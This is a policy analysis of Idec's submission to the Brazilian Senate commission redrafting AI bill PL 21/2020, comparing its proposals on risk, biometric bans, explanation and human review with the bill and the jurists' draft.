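# Idec's positions on Brazil's AI bill PL 21/2020 and its submission to the Senate commission of jurists

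## The bill, the commission and Idec's part in the debate

Idec (Instituto Brasileiro de Defesa do Consumidor) is a non-profit Brazilian consumer association founded in São Paulo in 1987. It is funded by its members and independent of companies, parties and governments. In June 2022 it wrote to a commission of legal experts whom the Senate had asked to replace PL (*projeto de lei*) 21/2020, an artificial intelligence bill that the Chamber of Deputies had already passed. Idec wanted duties that authorities could enforce, a right to have a person review automated decisions, and compensation for harm without proof of fault.

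Idec's arguments draw on two older laws. The Consumer Defence Code of 1990 (the Consumer Code) gives consumers rights to clear information, safety and compensation. The general data protection law of 2018 (LGPD) governs the use of personal data and lets people ask for a review of decisions made solely by automated processing. Idec had campaigned for the Consumer Code before Congress passed it (Idec, 2022). In 2021 it won a court case against ViaQuatro, the operator of a São Paulo metro line, over the use of facial recognition on passengers without their consent.

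### How PL 21/2020 passed the Chamber

Deputy Eduardo Bismarck introduced PL 21/2020 in February 2020. He argued that AI was spreading so fast that Congress had to legislate on the rights and duties of those who develop and use it, according to the Coalizão Direitos na Rede (2022), a network of 51 civil society and academic organisations that work on digital rights. García and Venturini (2024), in *Participação Cidadã e Regulação da Inteligência Artificial*, an article in the journal of the research centre InternetLab, trace the idea of legislating on AI to Brazil's adoption of the OECD's AI recommendation in May 2019. Four months later, Senator Styvenson Valentim presented PL 5051/2019, a bill built on similar principles, which then remained in the Senate without a committee debate.

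Bismarck's bill moved much faster. Luísa Canziani, its rapporteur in the Chamber's science and technology committee, wrote a substitute, a complete replacement text. The Chamber considered it under the urgency procedure, which lets deputies skip formalities and waiting periods. García and Venturini found only three public hearings, and they criticize the speed for leaving no room for debate among the different sectors. The coalition had made the same complaint just before the vote, saying that Congress had spent four years on the Marco Civil da Internet, Brazil's basic internet law, and was giving AI a few months.

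The deputies approved Canziani's text on 29 September 2021 by 413 votes to 15. Earlier versions had allowed public authorities to request impact reports, which describe an AI system's life cycle and the measures taken against its risks. The law firm TozziniFreire noted in *House of Representatives approves the Brazilian “Legal Framework for Artificial Intelligence”* (2021) that the final text no longer included this power. Deputies also rejected two amendments during the vote, one to require impact reports for high-risk AI and one on diversity measures in public administration. The bill was the first on AI in Latin America to get past the committee stage.

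### Ten articles of aims and principles

The text that the Câmara dos Deputados sent to the Senate has ten articles. Article 1 introduces "foundations and principles" for AI, with guidelines for public authorities. Article 2 defines an AI system as a computational process that works towards goals set by humans, can learn to perceive and interpret its surroundings, and makes predictions, recommendations, classifications or decisions. The definition excludes automation that only follows preprogrammed parameters.

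The bill's aims, set out in Article 3, include economic development, competitiveness, research and better public services. Article 4 lists fifteen foundations, among them free enterprise, freedom of business models and the encouragement of self-regulation through codes of conduct, as well as human rights, non-discrimination and privacy. The last is harmony with other laws, including the LGPD and the Consumer Code.

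The eight principles in article 5 cover beneficial purpose, respect for human dignity, non-discrimination, "search for neutrality", transparency, safety, responsible innovation and the availability of data. Their legal force varies. The neutrality principle is expressly a recommendation that developers and operators look for unlawful bias and reduce it. The transparency principle gives people a right to be told certain things, such as that they are talking to a chatbot. Under the data principle, the most concrete of the eight, training an AI system on protected texts and databases does not infringe copyright as long as it does not harm the owner's normal exploitation of the work.

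Articles 6 and 7 are addressed mainly to the state. Under article 6, authorities may write specific rules for AI only when "absolutely necessary" to secure compliance with existing law. They must work sector by sector, in proportion to concrete risks, and after public consultation and a regulatory impact analysis. The same article makes fault-based liability the default for future rules, except in consumer relations. Under this type of liability, a victim is compensated only if the person who caused the harm was at fault. Article 7 covers the promotion of AI through investment, training, teaching methods and international cooperation. Article 8 assigns the guidelines to the federal executive and its sectoral bodies, which would "establish rights, duties and responsibilities". Article 9 reserves the subject to federal law, and article 10 sets a ninety-day period before the law takes effect.

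In 2021, the Chamber's bill stated the values Brazil attached to AI, but it left most of companies' duties for sector regulators to define later and set no penalties.

### The commission of jurists

The Senate now had three AI bills: PL 5051/2019, PL 21/2020 and PL 872/2021. On 17 February 2022 the Senate's president, Rodrigo Pacheco, set up a commission of 18 jurists to draft a single bill to replace them. Ricardo Villas Bôas Cueva, a judge of the Superior Court of Justice, chaired the commission, and Laura Schertel Mendes, a law professor at the University of Brasília, was rapporteur. The other members included Claudia Lima Marques, a specialist in consumer law, and the data protection scholars Bruno Bioni and Danilo Doneda. Doneda died before the commission finished, and it dedicated its report to him.

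More than 50 civil society organisations immediately wrote to Pacheco to protest that the commission had no Black or Indigenous jurists. According to press reports from the time, which García and Venturini cite, the public hearings were partly a response to that criticism.

The commission began work on 30 March 2022 with a plan under four headings: what AI is and why to regulate it, its effects, rights and duties, and accountability and oversight. It held twelve hearing panels on 28 and 29 April and 12 and 13 May, where speakers had fifteen minutes each, in person or by video. Mendes summarized their testimony at a meeting on 18 May, recorded in the Senado Federal's *Ata da 6ª Reunião, Ordinária, da Comissão de Juristas* (2022). She found broad agreement on all four days that Brazil needed concrete rules and procedures as well as principles. She reported more disagreement about how to handle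 liability, but said the specialists had firmly criticized the liability clause in PL 21/2020.

Five thematic groups then started drafting. On 9 and 10 June the commission held an international seminar of seven panels, with speakers such as the computer scientist Stuart Russell, the legal scholar Mireille Hildebrandt and officials of the European Commission. The Senate's advisers contributed a study of AI regulators in 31 countries. Anyone could send a written paper, and the commission counted 102. According to the Senado Federal's *Relatório Final* (2022), the members approved their report unanimously on 1 December. The report is dated 6 December 2022 and runs to about 900 pages. It opens with the replacement bill (the jurists' draft), followed by extracts from the hearings and papers.

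### Who spoke and who wrote

The commission said it had organised the hearings to bring in many sectors, but it published no figures. García and Venturini worked out the figures from the Senate's lists. They counted 61 speakers, some of whom appear twice because they belonged to two sectors.

| Sector | Hearings | Written papers |
|---|---|---|
| Academia | 26 (41.3%) | 13 (12.4%) |
| Private sector | 19 (30.2%) | 37 (35.2%) |
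| Civil society | 13 (20.6%) | 19 (18.1%) |
| Government | 5 (7.9%) | 6 (5.7%) |
| Individuals | – | 30 (28.6%) |

The two columns differ because the commission chose the speakers, mainly academics and most of them lawyers, while the written call was open to anyone with time to answer it. Business had more time to do so, and 32 of the 37 private-sector papers came from trade associations and similar groups. Civil society made up about a fifth of each column.

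The business share of the papers is probably understated. García and Venturini used the Senate's labels for the written papers, and they noticed that most "individuals" had ties to some institution. For example, the Senate lists one paper from the law firm Peck Advogados twice, once as the work of an individual and once under the private sector. Venturini herself spoke at the hearings for the digital-rights organisation Derechos Digitales, where both researchers work. Their counts are easy to check against the published lists, though, and their interpretation is cautious.

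They found that only four of the 19 civil society papers came from organisations whose concerns go beyond technology policy: the security and development institute Igarapé, the children's rights institute Alana, an association of Black women jurists, and Idec. Trade unions sent nothing. Idec was therefore unusual in writing on behalf of people who encounter AI as customers of a pharmacy, a bank or a dating app.

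### Idec's letter

Idec did not speak at the hearings. The Senado Federal's final report lists the speakers on all twelve panels, and none represented Idec. The names that the chair read out on the first day, in the Senado Federal's *Notas Taquigráficas* (2022), and those for the last day, in its *Ata da 5ª Reunião, Ordinária, da Comissão de Juristas* (2022), confirm this for panels 1 to 3 and 10 to 12. Bruno Miragem did speak on panel 9 for Brasilcon, a separate institute for consumer law and policy.

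Idec contributed an 18-page letter dated 30 June 2022 (the June 2022 letter). Its seven signatories were executive coordinator Carlota Aquino Costa Salgueiro de Souza, three other managers, and two lawyers and a researcher from the programme on telecommunications and digital rights. Idec presented the letter as a response to the public call for contributions, praised the commission's work so far and offered further help, for instance at public hearings.

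The letter follows the numbering of the commission's work plan so that members could compare its comments with others on the same point. Idec skipped the items on the definition of AI, ethical codes and regulatory sandboxes (supervised trials of new products under relaxed rules), and named civil liability and transparency as the most important to it. Much of the material it cites in support comes from abroad, mainly from European Parliament reports, the European Commission's 2020 white paper on AI, and recommendations by UNESCO and the Council of Europe. The Brazilian material is mostly existing law and Idec's own cases.

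Idec wrote its letter twenty days after the deadline for written papers. Mendes had announced on 18 May that the commission was extending that deadline to 10 June, and the final report gives the same date. The commission still accepted the letter and listed it as document 95, under civil society. It also listed a paper that the Coalizão Direitos na Rede emailed on the morning of 30 June. It is unclear whether the commission had formally granted more time or simply accepted late papers.

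By 30 June the hearings were over, the rapporteur had publicly summarized the main complaints against PL 21/2020, and the drafting groups had been working for six weeks. The vote on the final text was still five months away, so the letter could have influenced it. But where the jurists' draft agrees with Idec, the commission had often heard the same point from others first, so agreement alone is weak evidence that Idec persuaded anyone.

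### Idec and the coalition

Idec belongs to the Coalizão Direitos na Rede, and the two papers of 30 June are easy to confuse. Three people signed the coalition's paper: its executive secretary, Fabricio Solagna, and the two contacts for its AI working group, Cynthia Picolo and André Fernandes. None of them signed for Idec, which appears as number 23 in the list of 51 member organisations at the end. In her covering email, Picolo refers to "undersigned" entities, which could suggest that every member signed, but the coalition attached only the list of members, without separate signatures.

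Idec and the coalition clearly shared drafts, however. Several sentences on transparency are almost identical in both papers, except that the coalition's has "citizens" where Idec's has "consumers". It is impossible to tell from the texts who copied from whom. It would be a mistake to count the two papers as independent opinions on those points.

The coalition also made proposals that do not appear in Idec's letter. It devoted whole sections to competition law and to a copyright exception for text and data mining, and it asked for a ban on autonomous weapons. Membership of a coalition of 51 organisations is weak evidence that Idec supports each of its demands, so this report attributes to Idec below only the positions in its own letter.

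### From the jurists' draft to PL 2338/2023

The jurists could not introduce legislation themselves, so Pacheco presented their draft in the Senate in 2023 as PL 2338/2023. It had more than forty articles, compared with ten in PL 21/2020. The Senate approved the bill on 10 December 2024. It then needed approval from the Chamber of Deputies, which had passed PL 21/2020 a little over three years earlier.

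## Enforceable duties, bans and audits instead of general principles

Article 6 of PL 21/2020 would have allowed sector regulators to add rules for AI only when "absolutely necessary", so most AI would have stayed under Brazil's existing laws. One body might have dealt with credit scoring and another with medical diagnosis, and no authority would have been responsible for AI as a whole.

The bill required regulators to compare a system's risks with its possible social and economic benefits, and with the risks of similar systems that do not use AI. A regulator assessing a facial recognition gate at a stadium, for example, would have had to consider the shorter queues and the mistakes human guards make. This is a sensible test for products that replace an unreliable human process. But the bill had no list of prohibited uses, so a large benefit to many people could in principle outweigh a serious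 harm to a few.

Regulators were to use flexible methods for low-risk systems. For high-risk ones, they could request information about safety measures, within the limits of trade secrecy. This power was weak because it applied only after a regulator had found a high risk, and finding the risk would often require the same information.

The bill relied heavily on companies to regulate themselves. Article 4 (VII) encouraged codes of conduct, which companies could cite as a sign of compliance. Under article 8, sectoral bodies would recognise self-regulatory institutions and monitor how companies managed risk. The text that the Câmara dos Deputados approved set no penalties, so a company that ignored its principles would be penalised only if it also broke another law, such as the LGPD, or a sector regulator's rules.

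### Idec's alternative

Idec did not discuss these clauses in its June 2022 letter. It criticised PL 21/2020 by name only on transparency, review and liability. On risk, it described a different system, based largely on its European sources. Its proposals appear under several headings but form a sequence.

Idec's proposal begins with an impartial assessment of the system before anyone uses it. The competent authority would regulate this assessment using concrete criteria. Idec did not specify who would carry it out or pay for it, which matters because a company that assesses its own product has a reason to be lenient.

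The assessment would place the system in one of four classes: unacceptable risk, high risk, moderate or limited risk, and low or minimal risk. Idec wanted the class to depend on how badly the system could affect human rights, democracy and the rule of law, how widely it would be used, and how likely, lasting and reversible the harm would be. Technical features such as traceability, explainability, security and the degree of automation would also count. Authorities would also keep an open-ended list of high-risk sectors, uses and purposes. Because these choices determine which rules apply to each product, Idec wanted the authorities to make them publicly, with social participation.

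The European Commission's white paper used a narrower test, treating a system as high-risk only if both its sector and its particular use were likely to create significant risks. Idec cited this test and then added its own broader criteria, without explaining how the two relate. An advertising system, for instance, might be high-risk under Idec's criteria but not under the white paper's, since advertising is not an obviously dangerous sector.

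Idec defined high-risk systems as those with significant or unknown risks that safeguards could adequately reduce. After public deliberation, the competent authority would approve or reject each system, and it could attach conditions to approval, such as publishing an annual impact report. This amounts to licensing, the most demanding part of Idec's scheme. Idec did not estimate how many systems would need approval or how many staff the authority would need to examine them.

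An impact report would contain at least four things:

- a systematic description of the system and its purposes, including the legitimate interests behind any data collection;
- an assessment of whether the system is necessary and proportionate;
- an assessment of the risks to consumers' rights and freedoms;
- the measures planned to avoid or reduce those risks.

Idec also wanted audits, because explaining a system to individuals has limits. Most users cannot fully understand how AI works, and some harms are visible only across whole groups. A rejected loan applicant, for example, cannot tell from one decision whether the lender turns down Black applicants more often. Specialised public staff would audit high-risk systems at regular intervals, without waiting for a complaint. Companies would have to give the auditors the algorithms and data sets, including data the system produced in use.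 Developers would have to withdraw a system if they could not correct a discriminatory bias or if it was too opaque to audit.

Idec argued that AI involves too many fields for a single regulator. It wanted several authorities to cooperate, as the consumer, competition and data protection authorities and federal prosecutors had done over WhatsApp's privacy policy. The main tools it proposed were the power to refuse approval, audits, the withdrawal of faulty systems and compensation for victims. It did not propose any fines.

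### The call for a biometric ban

Idec asked for a "total ban" on facial recognition, on the recognition of emotions, gender and age, and on other remote biometric technologies that allow mass surveillance or discriminatory targeted surveillance. These systems analyse people's faces or bodies from a distance, usually through cameras, and Idec considered them too dangerous for any approval procedure.

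Idec argued mainly that such tools can identify people, single them out and follow them wherever they go. It feared that this would violate privacy and equality, discourage people from protesting and help the authorities treat protest as a crime. It believed existing law could not adequately contain these risks.

The scope of the ban is unclear, however. Idec called for a total ban in the part of its letter about risk, but in the part about bias it described its position as concerning facial recognition, biometric identification and other surveillance "in public spaces". It then recommended the open letter of the campaign Tire Meu Rosto da Sua Mira ("Get my face out of your sights"), which it said explained why such systems should not be used for public security.

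These three bans would cover different uses. A total ban could stop an employer from monitoring employees' emotions in a private office, while a ban limited to public spaces would not. A ban limited to public security would not have covered the metro advertising system that Idec had taken to court.

### ViaQuatro's cameras on the São Paulo metro

ViaQuatro, the operator of Line 4, had installed cameras in "interactive digital doors" at seven stations to target advertising on digital panels. According to Biometric Update's *Metro facial biometrics, emotion, gender detection system legitimacy disputed in Brazil court*, the system came from the US company AdMobilize and allegedly detected passengers' emotion, age and gender without using personal information. Access Now, an international digital rights organisation, disputed this and intervened in the case.

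Idec had sued ViaQuatro in 2018. In her judgment, Patrícia Martins Conceição recorded that Idec wanted the company to stop collecting the data immediately and prove that it had switched off the cameras, or pay R$50,000 a day. Idec objected to the lack of consent and also argued that the software, which sorted passengers into men and women, could misclassify and discriminate against trans and non-binary people.

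Conceição ruled against ViaQuatro in May 2021 and ordered it to pay R$100,000 in collective moral damages, which compensate for harm to a group. The central question was whether Brazilian law allowed facial recognition on metro passengers without their consent, according to Global Freedom of Expression's *O caso das câmeras de reconhecimento facial no Metrô de São Paulo* (2022). Both sides appealed, as did public defenders and prosecutors. On 10 May 2023, the São Paulo Court of Justice ruled against ViaQuatro again and raised the payment to R$500,000, Idec (2023) reported.

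The case partly supports both sides of the debate on PL 21/2020. Idec won without any AI law, which suggests that existing laws can work. But the appeal ruling came about five years after the lawsuit began, and the central question was consent. A company that obtained valid consent might be able to use the same cameras, which Idec's total ban would prevent.

### The dispute over a law of principles

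Idec did not argue in its letter that a law based on principles was a mistake in itself, but others did. The Senado Federal's *Nota Informativa* (2022), the legislative advisers' summary of the written papers, records their objections. Derechos Digitales argued that ethics alone could not balance rights with economic development. A research centre at the Fundação Getúlio Vargas complained that the bill did not clearly assign responsibilities or set penalties. A group at Mackenzie University pointed out that the bill did not define which bodies could enforce it. The advisers did not name Idec among these critics.

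The Coalizão Direitos na Rede explained the problem in the most detail. It argued that a regulator created under PL 21/2020 would have had almost nothing to do, because the bill gave it almost no obligations to check or sanctions to apply. The coalition questioned whether Brazil should keep creating a new authority for each new technology, but it also feared that the law would not be enforced without an independent body. Its proposed bans included predictive policing and social scoring (rating people's trustworthiness from their behaviour or personality), neither of which Idec mentioned.

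Data Privacy Brasil, a research and training organisation, had criticised the bill's original version more moderately. It warned that principles with little legal force would be hard to enforce, but accepted that strict lists of permitted and forbidden practices had also proved insufficient. It recommended combining the two. Its founder, Bruno Bioni, later joined the commission of jurists.

Most business groups wanted to keep the principles. In September 2021, fifteen associations supported Canziani's text in ABES's *Manifesto Multissetorial em Defesa do Marco Legal para a Inteligência Artificial*. ABES represents software companies, and the other signatories included the technology association Brasscom and the national association of credit bureaus. They pointed out that companies use AI for purposes as varied as oil prospecting and farming, often without personal data, so they opposed advance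 bans and wanted sector regulators to judge each use in context. They also argued that Brazil's existing laws and institutions already protected individual rights, so the country did not need a new authority or specific penalties, especially when public money was short.

IBRAC (2022), an institute that studies competition, consumer affairs and trade, was also mainly concerned with flexibility. It told the commission that very specific rules would be an exercise in "futurology" and might impose the same standard on very different applications. According to the Senado Federal summary, Brasscom wanted a narrow definition of AI to avoid overregulation, and the internet association Abranet warned of duplicate and contradictory obligations.

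These are good reasons not to write detailed technical requirements into a law, because they can quickly become outdated. The same reasons are less convincing against a duty to assess and document risks, which a company can fulfil whatever technology it uses. The argument from existing laws also depends on someone discovering the harm, which is difficult if nobody outside the company can examine the system.

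IBRAC itself accepted some binding duties. It suggested minimum procedures for every AI product, with stricter explanation requirements and audits only for riskier systems. It illustrated the difference in risk by contrasting facial recognition of criminal suspects with an algorithm that selects advertisements on a social network. ViaQuatro's system fits neither example neatly because it analysed faces to target advertising.

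### What the jurists wrote

The commission of jurists agreed with the critics that the law needed binding duties and penalties, but it adopted only part of the scheme Idec proposed.

| | PL 21/2020 | Idec | Jurists' draft |
|---|---|---|---|
| Risk classification | Sector regulators, case by case | Impartial assessment, four classes | Provider's own assessment, which the authority can overrule |
| High-risk systems | Regulators may request information | Public deliberation and official approval | Impact assessment, shared with the authority |
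| Audits | None | Regular public audits of high-risk systems | Outside audits of impact assessments in cases the authority chooses |
| Supervision | Sectoral bodies | Several authorities in cooperation | Central authority, coordinating with sector regulators |
| Penalties | None | No fines proposed | Fines, suspension and other sanctions |

The draft in the Senado Federal's final report differed most from Idec's proposal in requiring every provider to classify its own systems before launch. The authority could move a system into a higher class, and a company could face penalties for a false or incomplete assessment.

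Article 17 listed fourteen high-risk purposes, including recruitment, credit scoring, health care and biometric identification. The authority could add others after public consultation, using criteria similar to Idec's, such as the scale of use, whether the harm was reversible and how hard the system was to explain or audit.

Companies would not need approval for high-risk systems, but they would have to update their impact assessments throughout a system's life, with some public participation. The authority would publish the conclusions in a database, except for trade secrets. Only government bodies would have to hold a public consultation and hearing before using a high-risk system.

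Article 14 of the draft banned three kinds of AI. It prohibited subliminal techniques that lead people to endanger their health or safety, and systems that exploit the vulnerabilities of groups, for example because of age or disability, to the same effect. It also prohibited universal social scoring by the state where it was illegitimate or disproportionate.

Remote biometric identification was not on this list, but article 15 allowed its continuous use for public security in publicly accessible spaces only under a specific federal law and with a judge's authorisation, in connection with an individual criminal prosecution. Even then, the authorities could use it only for crimes with a maximum sentence of more than two years, searches for victims or missing people, and crimes in progress. The article would have worked as a temporary ban until Congress passed that law. The commission explained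 that many contributions had warned of the danger, and Idec's letter was one of them.

Article 15 covered only public security, so it would not have applied to ViaQuatro's advertising system. The draft's specific rule for emotion recognition and biometric categorisation, which sorts people into groups by their physical features, was a duty to inform the people exposed. Trans and non-binary passengers might still have benefited from the draft's general ban on discriminatory systems.

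The jurists set a maximum fine of R$50 million per violation, a hundred times what the appeal court ordered ViaQuatro to pay. For private companies, the fine could not exceed 2% of the group's turnover in Brazil. The authority could also suspend a system or prohibit the use of particular databases. Codes of conduct remained voluntary, and the authority could treat following one as a sign of good faith when deciding on a penalty.

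By May 2024, the Senate committee working on PL 2338/2023 had written an explicit ban on real-time remote biometric identification in publicly accessible spaces, with exceptions. Idec (2024) objected that the exceptions were so broad that they were almost the rule, and asked the committee to delete them all. Even without exceptions, the ban would have been narrower than the total ban Idec requested in 2022, because it did not cover the recognition of emotions or gender.

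## Information, explanation and human review for consumers

Most AI that consumers encounter would have remained legal under all of these proposals. Banks could still score loan applicants, for example, and shops could personalise discounts. Idec therefore also wanted consumers to be able to find out how such systems had treated them and to challenge the results.

PL 21/2020 dealt with this in article 5 (V), its transparency principle. It gave people a right to clear, accessible and precise information on three matters:

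- that they are communicating directly with an AI system, such as a customer service chatbot;
- who operates the system;
- the general criteria that guide the system, if it could pose a relevant risk to fundamental rights.

The clause limited all three rights to protect trade secrets, and repeated that protection for the third. The text that the Câmara dos Deputados approved did not define a relevant risk or appoint anyone to identify one, so the company operating the system would have been the first to judge whether one existed.

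The chatbot rule also covers only systems that communicate with people, so it would not apply to one that scores a loan application in the background. The applicant could ask who operated that system, but only if she already suspected that it existed.

### Whether the LGPD gave more

Idec considered the bill's clause contrary to article 20 of the LGPD, which entitles people to a review of solely automated decisions that affect their interests and to "clear and adequate" information about the criteria and procedures behind them. Article 20 sets no threshold of relevant risk. It also covers information about a decision on one person, whereas the bill offered only the general criteria of a system.

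Idec cited IRIS, a Brazilian institute for internet research, for this argument. In *Marco Legal da Inteligência Artificial*, the institute's submission to the commission, Silva, Rodrigues and colleagues had called the bill a step backwards for users' rights. They also noted that article 20 protects trade secrets too, which Idec left out. The bill and article 20 were therefore closer on secrecy than Idec's letter suggests.

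The bill's supporters could also have pointed to article 4 (XV), on harmony with the LGPD and the Consumer Code. The bill did not repeal article 20 of the LGPD, so someone refused credit by a fully automated system could still have requested a review under that article. Idec was correct that the bill gave consumers less than article 20 did, but it overstated the conflict between the two.

Article 4's harmony requirement was a weak safeguard, though, because it had no rule for resolving conflicts. A company could have argued that a newer law written for AI took priority over an older, general data protection law. The bill also left open gaps in Article 20 of the data protection law, which does not cover decisions in which an employee has a real part or systems that use no personal data. In those cases, people would have had only the bill's three rights to information, with no right to a review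 under either law.

### Explaining a credit score

Idec wanted much more than either text offered. It called a system explainable if consumers can understand how the system reached a decision that affects them. Besides listing the input data, the company would have to disclose the inferences and correlations the system drew from the data over time, and the criteria and weights it applied.

Idec's example was the credit score. A credit bureau would have to disclose the weight of each factor, the correlations its system had found and the categories in which it had placed the consumer. Suppose that a woman has a low score because the bureau recorded a late phone bill, and because its system treats her two recent changes of address as a sign of unstable income. The bureau's duties would differ as follows:

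| | PL 21/2020 | Idec's standard |
|---|---|---|
| When it must answer | If scoring could pose a relevant risk to fundamental rights | Whenever the score affects a consumer |
| Data | General criteria, such as payment history | Her own record, including the late bill |
| Inferences | Nothing | That her moves suggest an unstable income |
| Categories | Nothing | The group of borrowers in which the system put her |
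| Weights | Nothing | How much each factor counted |
| Trade secrets | The bureau may withhold them | The bureau may not use them to block an explanation |

Under PL 21/2020, she would learn that payment history matters. Idec's standard would let her find out that the phone bill had lowered her score by, say, forty points, and send proof that she had paid on time. She could also object to the inference about her income, which she would not have guessed from a list of data sources.

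In many machine-learning models, a factor has no fixed weight because its effect depends on the other factors. A bureau could still estimate how much each factor changed a particular person's score, but different methods can give different answers. Idec did not discuss which methods would be good enough.

Idec grouped these duties under informational due process, a person's right to be informed about, understand and contest a decision made by processing data. It resembles the right to a fair trial, in which the parties know the evidence and can answer it. Idec wanted this right for every consumer, and for other people whenever a system could affect their fundamental rights.

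Idec also demanded that consumers be able to switch off or restrict AI, especially when it personalises a product, and that patients who prefer a human professional have an alternative of equal quality. It wanted companies to publish the complaints they receive and the outcomes, so that they correct a faulty system for everyone before the harm spreads.

### Tinder, pharmacies and WhatsApp

Research by Consumers International and Mozilla, which Idec supported, found that in several countries the dating app Tinder charged people different prices for its paid plan, Tinder Plus, based on personal characteristics, mainly age. Idec called this hidden and discriminatory, and argued that the Consumer Code requires clear and objective criteria for prices. Idec quoted no prices in its letter, so the commission could not judge from it how large the differences were. Many cinemas also charge by age,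 but they display their prices, whereas Tinder's users did not know that others were paying less.

At Idec's initiative, the national consumer secretariat was investigating pharmacy chains that asked customers for biometric data and their CPF, the individual taxpayer number. Idec argued that the chains did not need this information to provide their service. It also complained that nobody had confirmed whether they used AI, for example to set discounts. PL 21/2020 would have done little to help these customers, because a customer who gives her number to a cashier is not communicating with an AI system and cannot ask about the criteria of a system she does not know about.

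Idec's third case was the privacy policy that WhatsApp announced in January 2021. Idec objected that users had not received clear information about the sharing of their data within the Meta group and had not consented to it. This example is weaker because it concerns data sharing and contract terms, and Idec did not identify any decision made by AI.

### How human review left the LGPD

The original 2018 wording of article 20 of the LGPD guaranteed review "by a natural person", according to the *Tabela Comparativa*, a comparison of the successive texts by the law firm Machado Meyer. A provisional measure, MP 869/2018, removed those words the same year.

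Congress put the requirement back in 2019, when it converted the measure into law. The new paragraph left the details to the data protection authority, which would have to consider a company's nature and size or the volume of data it processed. The president vetoed the paragraph on 8 July. According to the Presidência da República's *Mensagem nº 288, de 8 de julho de 2019* (2019), human review of every fully automated decision would make many business models unviable, especially those of start-ups, and would disrupt credit risk analysis, affecting the supply and price of credit and even inflation.

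The president gave no figures for any of this. The argument about start-ups is also weak, because the authority could have written lighter rules for small companies, and a company would have needed a reviewer only when somebody asked for one.

Idec asked deputies and senators to overturn the veto in a note titled *O Legislativo precisa defender os consumidores!* It argued that human review was necessary to prevent discrimination and errors in automated models, and complained that the government's own leaders in Congress had agreed to the text. Congress upheld the veto on 2 October 2019. Another machine may therefore carry out the review, according to *Congresso aprecia veto ao artigo 20 da LGPD* (2019), an article by Serpro, the federal data-processing company. In an academic article on the right to review, Sardinha writes that unfair decisions may persist without human review, but that requiring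 it could to some extent discourage digital businesses.

PL 21/2020 had no rule on review, so it would not have restored the right to review by a natural person. Idec drafted a clause for the commission that did restore it, and described the clause as similar to the original article 20. The 2018 text, as Machado Meyer reproduces it, covered decisions made "solely" on the basis of automated processing. Idec's clause omits that word but is otherwise almost identical.

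Omitting "solely" would have widened the right considerably. If a bank employee glances at a computer's recommendation before rejecting a loan, the bank can argue that the decision was not solely automated. Silva and colleagues wanted to remove the condition for this reason. They cited research on Brazilian public bodies, which often use automated tools to support decisions but generally do not leave the whole decision to them. If "solely" were read literally, almost nobody could demand a review. Idec did not point out the omission, but it probably made the change deliberately, since it cited their paper elsewhere in the letter and wrote that it wanted to expand the LGPD right.

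Idec also wanted a right that consumers could not waive and could use before, during and after a decision. It wanted reviewers to be easy to contact and to know human rights standards, and it wanted people to have the power to overturn automated decisions.

### Systems that nobody can explain

Some AI systems are "black boxes" whose results even their developers cannot explain in detail. Idec wrote that transparency, audits and review should ensure accountability where an explanation is impossible. In the same paragraph, it demanded that companies not use unexplainable AI where the risk is medium or moderate, or where it affects consumers.

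Taken literally, the second demand would exclude many AI systems. A bank's fraud detection affects a customer when it blocks her card, speech recognition affects her when she phones to complain, and a private clinic's software for reading X-rays affects its patients. These systems often rely on neural networks, whose individual results are hard to trace. The demand also applies regardless of how accurate a system is or how serious its effects are, so it would cover film recommendations as well as loans.

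The two positions are compatible only if the first concerns systems that do not affect consumers. Under the second, companies could not use an unexplainable system that affects consumers, so there would be nothing to audit or review. Idec's rule on withdrawing systems that are too opaque to audit is narrower, because an unexplainable system that passed an audit could stay in use. This rule is also easier to apply and is consistent with relying on audits where an explanation is impossible.

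Idec based the wider ban on the Consumer Code, which entitles consumers to adequate and clear information about a product's characteristics, quality, price and risks. This duty may not require an explanation of every result. A drug manufacturer, for example, can list a medicine's ingredients and side effects without knowing exactly how it works in the body. Idec's argument is stronger when the unexplained result is the price, as with Tinder Plus.

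### Secrecy and cost

IBRAC thought even PL 21/2020 might require too much disclosure. It asked the commission to reconsider the duties to name the operator and to disclose general criteria, and warned that naming the operator could conflict with privacy. It also wanted the bill to protect "competitively sensitive information" as well as trade secrets, so that companies would not have to give their rivals an advantage.

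IBRAC accepted that a company can explain a result without publishing its source code. But its main argument was that greater transparency may make it easier for others to find what makes a system competitive, which might give companies less reason to develop such systems. It also argued that audits would take time and money and might require a public authority to carry them out.

Idec wanted companies to invoke secrecy only in specific, exceptional cases, and never to obstruct consumers' rights or public oversight. But it agreed with IBRAC that the transparency required of a system should depend on how much harm the system could do. They disagreed mainly about what should happen when an explanation would reveal valuable information.

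Telling one consumer the reasons for her credit score reveals little about the credit bureau's model, but a competitor that collected thousands of such explanations might be able to reconstruct part of it. Idec recognised that secrecy could limit what companies tell the public, and this was one of its reasons for wanting audits.

### Individual rights in the jurists' draft

The commission of jurists gave individual rights their own chapter. In the explanatory statement that opens the Senado Federal report, it used the term "informational due process" and applied it to fully or partly automated decisions. Like Idec, the commission dropped the restriction to "solely" automated decisions.

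The draft required companies to tell people, before they signed a contract or used a system, whether the interaction or decision was automated, what the system did, which categories of personal data it used, what role humans played and how accurate it was. This duty applied whether or not the system posed a relevant risk, so a pharmacy that used AI to set discounts would have had to tell its customers.

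Anyone affected could then request a free explanation in understandable language. The company would have fifteen days to answer and could extend the deadline once by another fifteen days. The explanation under Article 8 would cover the main factors in the decision, the data and their source, and the criteria applied to that person, with their weighting "when appropriate".

This is close to what Idec wanted for credit scores, but a credit bureau could still have tried to withhold the weights. The draft did not define when weighting is appropriate. For high-risk systems such as credit scoring, article 20 (V) also made the duty to help people interpret the results subject to trade secrets, which a bureau could have cited.

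Article 9 let people contest decisions that had relevant legal effects or a significant impact on their interests. They could correct wrong data and challenge inferences based on unsuitable data or unreliable statistics. The woman with two changes of address could have used this right to challenge the conclusion about her income. Idec's clause had a lower threshold and covered any decision that affected a person's interests.

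People could request human intervention in the same serious decisions, or a review of them. The draft made one exception, which Idec had not proposed. A company that proved human review was impossible could use another effective method, as long as it reconsidered the decision in light of the person's arguments and repaired any damage. Impossibility is a stricter test than expense, so the president's reasons for the 2019 veto would not have justified the exception. A human had to make the final determination where a decision was hard to reverse or could endanger someone's life or physical safety. Idec had asked for this in medical diagnosis and treatment.

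The draft also gave people a right to fair treatment and to the correction of discriminatory bias. It prohibited discrimination by age, among other characteristics, but allowed companies to treat groups differently if they could demonstrate a reasonable and legitimate purpose. Tinder could have kept its age-based prices only if it could demonstrate such a purpose.

The jurists did not adopt Idec's ban on unexplainable systems. At most, poor explainability could put a type of system on the high-risk list, which would bring more documentation, testing and human supervision. Supervisors would have to be aware of the tendency to trust the system's results too much. The chapter on rights did not include the general right to switch AI off that Idec had requested, or a duty to publish complaints.

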